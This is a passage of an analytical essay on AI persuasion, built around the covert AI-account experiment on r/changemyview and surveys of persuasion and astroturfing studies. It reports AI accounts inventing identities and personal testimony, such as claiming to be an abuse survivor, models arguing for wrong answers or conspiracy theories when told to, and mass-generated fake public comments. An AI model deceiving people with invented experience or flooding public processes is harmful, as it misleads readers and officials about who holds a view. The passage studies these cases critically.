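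In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or being a survivor. In 46.1%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering. It claimed authority from personal experience in 64.7% of comments and appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8%. Nearly all the comments (93.3%) disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 72.6% conceded something or agreed in part, so many must have done both.

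Jaidka and Ahmed counted cues for three mental shortcuts: confirmation bias in 24.4% of comments, representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) in 40.5%, and availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) in 43.8%. These shares are well below the large majority reported in their abstract.

The labelling seems reasonably sound. The two researchers reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. For the mental shortcuts, two people checked 400 labels and agreed with the LLM about 95% of the time, though Jaidka and Ahmed warn that this is an upper limit because they had used the same 400 cases to improve the instructions. Their comparison with human writers is weaker because it relies on earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human comments contain no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not label human comments from the same discussions. They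 also could not tell which model or condition had produced a comment, because the archive doesn't record it.

The team reported that no user ever raised the concern that an AI might have written its comments. This is weaker evidence of successful disguise than it sounds, because the forum's Rule 3 may have kept users who suspected a machine from saying so. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that the rule would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts.

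The team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Administrata attributes the bans to automated spam filters, so the accounts' behaviour may have revealed them even though their prose did not. The remaining 13 kept posting about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averaged 7,000.

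### The dispute

The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had finished collecting data. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both, one moderator told The Atlantic for *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

The researchers mainly argued that the experiment had to be realistic. Earlier studies of persuasion had mostly used paid participants who knew that someone was observing them, whereas a propagandist would not ask permission. They said "an unaware setting was necessary" to find out how people respond to hidden persuasion. They added that they had posted little, had checked every comment, and had supported no harmful position. They also claimed to have honoured the spirit of the rule against bots because a person reviewed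 and posted each comment. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes their view that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, since anyone could already use the same models to manipulate an election.

The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. That is a good answer to the claim that the field knew nothing, but it only partly addresses the point about realism, since judging a reply offline is different from reading it as an answer to your own post. Their stronger argument was that the forum belongs to its members. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and would have declined this one. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested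 a way to get consent without ruining the study, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's discussion of secret war plans. Citizens can agree that a government may keep such plans secret without seeing any of them. Similarly, the team could have asked users in advance whether they would accept some deceptive research on the forum. The reader expected users to say no, which is a reason the team should have asked.

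The university's position shifted. Its ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and had given non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say the team moved from the "values based arguments" the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In its reply to the moderators' complaint, the university said it had formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before a study begins. But it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. After the story became public, it said it would investigate the case in detail and review its assessment process.

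Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company banned the remaining accounts, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, soon announced tighter checks to verify that users are human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). The researchers then apologised, agreed not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

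### What a content test would have missed

The comments were good by the forum's own measure. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens, found most of them reasonable, and more than once agreed with them. Willison called them "grade A slop", though people normally use "slop" for bad text. He objected that nobody had asked for them and that the team had not disclosed them.

One commenter on Retraction Watch's report asked why it mattered that an AI had written the words if the words had worked, especially on a forum where everyone uses a pseudonym. In a separate exchange, another commenter wrote that they change their mind online only when they sense they are talking to a person. They asked whether an LLM speaking as a single Black parent reflects what such parents go through or only a mixture of stereotypes.

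The first commenter has a good case for arguments like the one about teachers' pay. The person who wanted extra pay for some teachers could weigh the alternative without knowing who had proposed it. The comment about the shelter, however, is testimony, like the tenant's sentence about the 18% increase. From the text alone, it looks like a relevant contribution from a well-placed witness. But a moderator who counts accuracy as part of content can't finish judging such a comment without finding out who wrote it.

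Jaidka and Ahmed did not relate claims of personal experience to deltas, so how much these claims contributed to the comments' success is unknown. Suppose the 35% of comments without such claims did no better than human ones, winning deltas 2.7% of the time. The other 65% would then have needed a rate of about 21% to produce the 14.6% average of the three AI conditions, or about 10% to produce the lower overall rate of 7.7%. The 10% rate is easy to believe and the 21% rate isn't impossible, so invented experience could account for all of the advantage or very little of it.

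A human-only rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. A person can invent a job at a shelter as easily as a machine can, and moderators of a pseudonymous forum can't check either claim. The team also knew the rule against undisclosed AI and broke it. Users could protect themselves by ignoring all personal stories from strangers, but then they would also ignore real survivors.

The episode also shows that human review is not enough to satisfy the adoption rule. Someone on the team read every comment before or shortly after it was posted, but the reviewers were looking for harm and for slips that would reveal the AI. None of them believed they had been abused at 15, and none could have answered a question about it, so nobody had adopted that comment in the sense that matters for testimony.

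Labelling the shelter comment as AI-written would have done more, because its claim to have seen things firsthand would have been plainly absurd. Readers could still have judged its argument that it is wrong to generalize about whole groups, which doesn't depend on firsthand experience. But the team never posted a labelled comment for comparison or told a model to argue without claiming personal experience, so nobody knows how many deltas that argument would have won on its own.

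## Does a persuasive argument mean a good one?

A delta shows that a comment changed somebody's mind, but not that the comment was true or that the reader had a good reason to change. People who favour a content test need persuasiveness and quality to go together, at least roughly. If good arguments usually persuade readers and bad ones usually don't, a forum can let comments compete, whoever wrote them. But if a fluent writer can persuade readers of anything, knowing that a comment convinced people is very little help to a moderator deciding whether to keep it.

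Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't count how often persuasion leads people to the right one. Some instead use quiz questions with known answers. Others check the factual claims a model makes when arguing about policy.

### When the right answer is known

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to take a quiz while a persuader tried to influence most of them. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz, which had ten questions with two possible answers each. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders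 earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but the rules barred them from searching the web.

Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table gives the same figure for the others.

| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
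| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude beat the human persuaders in both directions. But the persuaders argued for each side about half the time, and the average of Claude's two figures is 68.8%, slightly worse than working alone. The average for human persuaders is 70.2%, exactly the same as working alone. If t is the share of questions on which Claude argues for the right answer, its partners break even when

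82.4t + 55.1(1 − t) = 70.2

which gives t ≈ 0.55. So on these figures, a persuader as good as Claude helps people only if it is on the right side more than 55% of the time, and the force of its arguments doesn't tell them whether it is.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's advantage, and the most robust was the density of words such as "completely" and "totally". They advise caution because a word count ignores how the writer used each word. If this feature does help explain the advantage, quiz takers were partly responding to confidence, which is not a reason to believe a claim.

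Even when Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose the right one more often than not. Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank by about a point per question, from 13 points at the start, and its success declined significantly only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People noticed that a source was unreliable and trusted it less, much as Benson-Tilsen says hearers do. They could do this because they had the same persuader for ten questions, whereas a forum reader who meets each account once has no track record to judge it by.

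### What makes a model persuasive

Many people worry that LLMs will win arguments by tailoring them to the reader. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side at random and measured their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Some opponents, both human and machine, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

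When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than against a human opponent who had no personal data (95% interval: 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812) when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% (interval: −16.2% to 77.3%), so it may have had no advantage. Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

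The intervals are wide, and larger experiments since then have found much smaller effects from tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the Zurich team's profiles made little difference on r/changemyview. Tailoring can also be honest. A tenant and an owner have different reasons to care about a rent cap, and an honest advocate would mention different ones to each.

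*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, looked more systematically for the source of the persuasive power. It had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An LLM with web search then scored the accuracy of the models' 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

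The table shows what each change did to a model's effect on opinions and to the share of its claims that were accurate, both in percentage points. "Post-training" means further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with newer post-training (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
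| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, where post-training was the same |
| Personal data about the participant | +0.4 | Not reported |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

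The most persuasive methods worked mostly by adding more claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations under that combination contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The listener therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 against 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 against 0.9).

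The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy seems to have fallen because a model that has to produce twenty facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. This is mixed news for a content test. The model persuaded people through statements that somebody could check, unlike flattery. But the participants apparently responded to the number of claims, and they had little means of noticing that the claims were becoming less accurate.

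A fact-based prompt does not make every newer model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, conversations with the models raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They also reused the fact-based prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues, which made Claude more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

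Chen and colleagues then had an LLM rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with a change of view. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative or sign a petition, had the strongest association, though they give no evidence that a policy is good. The change of view may have come first, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already been persuaded.

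### Towards the truth and away from it

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an encouraging result for people who trust readers with machine arguments. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence.

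Two follow-up studies found similar but smaller effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people and found that a short dialogue cut confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 10 points out of 100, and in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, by about 5. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs about Covid-19, a topic that matters more to people's own lives than the Kennedy assassination. Confidence fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and hardly changed in a control group.

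AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones, so we can't assume that its arguments persuade because they are true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers allowed several leading models to lie and told them to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it. Participants whom the model misled rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than participants whom it corrected.

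The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced large changes of belief more often than arguing for it, and a later correction removed the misleading effect. Honest conversations greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while deceptive ones did them little harm. An instruction to give only accurate information sharply weakened the case for conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them.

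A forum that runs its own bot can use that instruction in its prompt, but it can't control what a stranger told a model before pasting in the result.

Telling AI models to be truthful doesn't make them equally reliable on both sides of a debate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The conversations took about six minutes and moved candidate ratings by nearly four points in the United States and by more in the other two countries, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots can shift voter preferences*. The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

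Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, infer that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge, Nature Asia reports. Suppose supporters and opponents of the rent cap ask the same LLM for an honest case. One side may get more false claims than the other even though nobody meant to mislead, and a reader who judges the two comments by how well they are argued won't see the difference in accuracy.

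### Who does the checking

These claims take almost no effort to write but a long time to check. At five minutes each, a volunteer would need 110 minutes to check the 22 claims in one highly persuasive conversation, about twelve times as long as the average conversation lasted. Checking all 466,769 claims would take close to 39,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used an LLM, and a forum could do the same. The LLM would agree with professional fact-checkers most of the time, but it would check claims one at a time, so it would pass a comment that contains only accurate claims but omits the best contrary study.

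A forum can also reduce the work of checking comments by limiting each one to, say, three factual claims. Because the density of factual claims is what persuades, this would remove much of an LLM's advantage without affecting an honest tenant's letter. The rule would depend only on a comment's content. Its drawback is that it would also restrict an expert who has twenty relevant facts.

Someone who prefers a provenance test will say that this work is a reason to exclude AI. The quiz gives that view some support, because partners of a lying Claude scored 15.1 points below the solo score, while partners of a lying human scored 7.8 below it. But excluding Claude would also have removed the larger gain when it argued for the truth, which was 12.2 points against 7.8 for a human. So the case for exclusion depends on what the operators of AI accounts want. Where they mostly want to help, a ban makes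 readers worse informed. The adoption rule addresses the problem more directly, since it requires a person to check the twenty-two claims before anybody else has to.

### Surveys and forums

Sceptics think these experiments exaggerate the danger, because almost everyone was paid to take part, gave the persuader their attention and heard no rebuttal. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with cost estimates. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. But a campaign must also get people to talk to a chatbot. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in twenty wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Cheaper ways of recruiting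 people reduced this to $48.

They estimated that ordinary advertising costs $100 per supporter, which makes the chatbot look cheap. But they assumed that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in the real world, while an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring advertising down to about $7 per supporter, less than the chatbot. It is also hard to get many people to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar to do so, 73 sent it more than one message.

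Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet add much to the threat from ordinary campaigning, but they expected this to change as models improved. Models have since improved, but getting people to listen is still difficult. Kalla's later experiment is consistent with this, since eight weeks of covert AI persuasion hardly changed political views.

A forum, however, already has an audience. Members of r/changemyview read arguments without being paid, and the person who posted has asked for them. But most readers see a comment as a fixed text and aren't held in a conversation with its writer. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, though by their figures the message still moved opinions by about seven points. Other forum members can also post corrections, which nobody does in a survey. Corrections worked in the conspiracy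 experiments, but surveys can't show how often they would appear in a busy thread or whether people who had read the first comment would see them.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, came closer to forum conditions by having older LLMs answer real r/changemyview posts. Crowdworkers compared the replies with human comments that had won deltas, and in 83% of cases they thought the LLM's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Nearly every LLM reply expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title, which human winners seldom used. But the crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, and ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely match its measured effect, as Chen and colleagues point out in criticising similar tests by AI companies. Moderators who keep a comment because it looks convincing are making the same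 kind of guess.

### What a label changes

If readers respond to confidence and quantity, a label may do little to put them on guard. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label and by about one point compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although nearly everyone believed the label. Older readers did react against the AI label. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, and their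 messages were sober and factual. They expect that a label would hurt a more personal appeal more.

The result has held up with a newer model in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a GPT-5.6 chatbot in the week before the EU's disclosure duties took effect. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everybody in the unlabelled group had realised that they were talking to a chatbot, so the label added little information. This limits how far the study applies to forums, where readers may not know that AI wrote a post.

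In contrast, Ballot and colleagues found that confidence in the Covid theories fell nearly twice as far when participants thought they were talking to a person, even though the chatbot used the same prompt throughout. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. This could have biased the comparison, though the groups differed little on the characteristics the researchers measured. Boissin and colleagues had found no such gap. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people are warier of machines when the topic is health, or that they have become warier of machines in general. If so, labelling the chatbot as AI would have made a true argument less effective in this case.

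In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and varied only the stated author. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, readers gave the fallacious comments 3.35 when they believed a human had written them, 2.53 when they believed an AI had, and 2.40 when the page named no author. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label. The human label made readers less critical of faulty logic, and the AI label made them no more critical than no label did.

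This matters for a forum that requires AI text to be marked, because an unmarked comment then implies a human author. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar effect in an experiment with images. Labelling the AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones, and more sceptical of true claims shown beside labelled ones. A member who posted an LLM's fallacies unmarked would benefit from other members' honesty.

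Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did find a disclosure that worked. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and participants said they had argued back more in their minds. A forum could similarly ask commenters to state who is behind a comment and what they told the model to do. But it would have to rely on operators to answer truthfully, and the operators readers most need to know about have the least reason to be truthful.

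Such a warning also applies to good and bad arguments alike. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, argued for the consensus among academic economists. It persuaded fewer people when they had first heard that it was politically biased.

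## When voices are counted: astroturfing and public comments

One good comment on r/changemyview can change a mind, but a letter that only registers support for the rent cap matters as part of a total. Officials who give weight to that total need to know how many people it represents. They can't learn this by reading each letter closely, because five hundred polite and relevant letters look the same whether five hundred tenants or one campaigner sent them.

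### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received a record of more than 22 million comments, and that December the commissioners voted three to two for repeal. The New York Attorney General's office investigated the comments using tens of thousands of internal emails, along with invoices and bank records. In May 2021 it reported that nearly 18 million were fake. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* reproduces the opening of the report, which describes a fake comment urging repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

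The fakes came from both sides of the debate. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments and half a million letters to Congress. Its aim was to give the repeal "volume and intellectual cover". Another 9.3 million fakes supported net neutrality under invented names, according to the Attorney General's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2021) reposted. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that one 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of these using automated software. The two sides' fakes total 17.8 million, which leaves roughly four million comments that may be genuine.

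The industry campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to find supporters. The firms put real people's names to comments without asking them. One copied about 1.4 million names from a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake Comments*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. Three of the firms had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns to influence agencies and public officials. None of this required an LLM, and it cost only about 47 cents a message.

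Suppose a campaign writes one letter and sends it in the names of two people, only one of whom agreed to sign. Neither a content test nor a provenance test can distinguish the copies, because the wording is identical and the same staff wrote both. Yet only the copy from the person who agreed registers anyone's support, and an official would have to ask the people named to find out which copy that is.

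Researchers could still identify many of the fakes because the software that generated them filled in templates. Max Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, shows how one template split a sentence into eight slots and offered three interchangeable phrases for each, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of the sentence. A letter of five such sentences has about 12 billion billion versions, so every letter can be different. But the same 24 phrases per sentence recur in the same order, and the data scientist Jeff Kao found a campaign of 1.3 million comments built this way.

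Only about 800,000 of the 22 million comments seemed both unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of those wanted to keep net neutrality. The 800,000 excludes everybody who sincerely signed a form letter. Early tallies were also badly wrong. Before the Attorney General's report, Weiss put the total number of comments in favour of net neutrality at about five million, but investigators later found almost twice that many fake comments on that side.

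### Letters that never repeat

The same month as the Attorney General's report, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had detected the fraud because it was fairly crude, and warned that AI would make it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. Weiss, then a Harvard student, had already tried this.

In October 2019 Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on old public comments. He then wrote a program to submit its output to a federal website as comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Courts had already blocked similar changes in three other states, in part because officials had not properly considered comments. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments. Weiss stopped once they made up more than half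 of the total (55.3% of 1,810), then formally withdrew them.

Many of the generated comments were relevant. They discussed coverage, costs and paperwork, and some described invented personal experiences. Weiss asked 108 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to identify which comments a bot had written, after practice on easier examples. They classified the generated comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the same as chance. An official who knows Medicaid might have done better, but anyone who simply counted the comments would have mistaken one student's submissions for the views of a majority of the public.

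The following year, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran an experiment on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

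Legislators answered AI-written emails about two percentage points less often than emails written by students. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health, while the gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few mistakes revealed AI authorship. In the opening of one email, Rebecca Johnson introduced herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Models now make such mistakes much less often.

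Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the legislator's office found an email credible, which is reasonable, though a reply doesn't show that a vote changed. The students' letters weren't from constituents either, since a program had sent them to legislators all over the country, yet offices answered them. The offices could perhaps spot some clumsy prose, but they had no routine way to notice that a well-written letter wasn't from a constituent.

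In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) at George Washington University judged that existing safeguards made the chatbot unlikely to bring new problems to federal rulemaking. This was partly right, because false names and mass mailings were old problems. But the fake comments of 2017 were exposed mostly because they were repetitive, and an LLM can write a different letter every time.

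### Fights over solar farms and gas heaters

One of the best-documented cases of suspected fake public comments in 2026 may not have involved AI. Open Road Renewables planned a $98 million solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Before a state hearing, the company's vice president, Doug Herling, reviewed the public comments and found at least 34 from people who had apparently given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county. All 34 opposed the project. A Canary Media reporter looked up every name in voter and telephone records and could place only one in the stated town, and an email to that person bounced (*Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?*, 2026).

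Herling then counted the comments again, leaving out the apparent fakes, the anonymous comments and the duplicates. More than 78% of the remaining commenters favoured the project, as did just over 58% of those in Morrow County and 44% of those in the three townships where the company would build. Opponents had been telling people that residents were ten to one against the project.

Herling works for the developer, and some of the anonymous comments he threw out may have come from real residents who didn't want to quarrel with their neighbours. Even if his count is perfect, the majority is for or against the project depending on whether the relevant public is the neighbours, the county or all commenters, and removing fake comments doesn't settle which it is.

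The Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspect comments but held that substantial opposition existed without them. It relied heavily on resolutions by local governments. One of these had passed 2–1 after one township trustee changed his mind, and the siting board's staff had then reversed its recommendation. Herling testified that opponents had used exaggerated figures to win over local officials. If he is right, deleting the fake comments from the record came too late, because officials had already acted on a false impression of what residents thought. By August, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), Ohio's regulators had done little about fake comments.

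AI plays a larger part in reports from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The district had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver them. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to the firm, in an investigation that Government Technology reprinted.

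It is unclear how much of the text an LLM wrote. CleanTechnica (March 2026) states that CiviClick's platform generated the comments, while Planning Magazine writes only that an AI platform "may have helped". CiviClick advertises itself as "AI-powered", but that doesn't establish who or what worded a particular email.

The stronger evidence concerns who sent the emails, not whether AI wrote them. The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the message and knew nothing about it (CleanTechnica, February 2026). Three denials are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and other people may well have agreed to have one sent. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North Carolina. California state legislators have asked the attorney general to investigate. Nobody knows whether the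 emails changed any votes, but the rules would have passed if two board members had voted the other way.

Emails sent through Speak4, another platform with AI features, reached the board of the Bay Area Air District, which was considering limits on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had funded a group fighting the rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. An official deciding whether a wave of emails had started with worried householders would want to know about that funding, and nothing in the emails would show it.

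### A counter that one person could move

A count can also be false when every comment in it is genuine. Until September 2026, people who attached a file to a comment on the federal website regulations.gov could say that the file contained the views of several people. The form then asked how many, and the site added whatever number they entered, up to 999,999, to the public total.

The question was useful to organisations submitting petitions, but a single person could answer it with an invented number. Marcum, one of the former officials who counted comments on the site, tested this with Abigail Haddad on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) also describes a proposed change to federal grant rules. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments as a sign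 of public interest, and the site showed 496,606, but the agency had posted only 164,654.

Marcum and Haddad published the flaw in July. By comparing archived copies of the website's code, they later found that the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. The agency has not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad say they can't prove anyone inflated that number, but can't think of another explanation. A gap between comments received and comments posted doesn't prove inflation, since the Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical copies. On one water rule it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095.

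### What the flooding cases can show

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that AI is overloading governments more widely. They define flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. They used an LLM to search for cases across 2,288 government services in 12 countries and a human reviewer to check them. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that requests had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

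That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials attributed 58 of them to AI, and only outside sources did so for the other 26. The cases include comments on local development plans in the UK, environmental assessments in Germany and Japan's national energy plan. In 87% of cases, people used LLMs to help write text. There was no sign yet of agents operating government websites by themselves, and most people involved seemed to be acting in good faith.

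These figures don't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. The collection includes only cases that someone blamed on AI, so it can't be used to test whether such blame is accurate. Only 25 of the cases had yearly figures, and some of those were rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that any rival explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it looks, because officials follow the same news and AI is a convenient thing to blame for a backlog. On the other hand, the collection probably misses many real cases, because a short form filled in by an LLM looks just like one filled in by a person.

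Even where AI did cause a surge, the extra letters may represent real people. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, and nobody would call the additional residents fake. LLMs similarly make it easier to write to a ministry. An official who sees three times as many letters as last year, all fluent and slightly alike, may be looking at one campaigner with a script or at thousands of people writing for the first time. Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches. If they misjudged who was behind a batch, they excluded people who had taken part because writing had become easier.

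### Judging accounts by what they do

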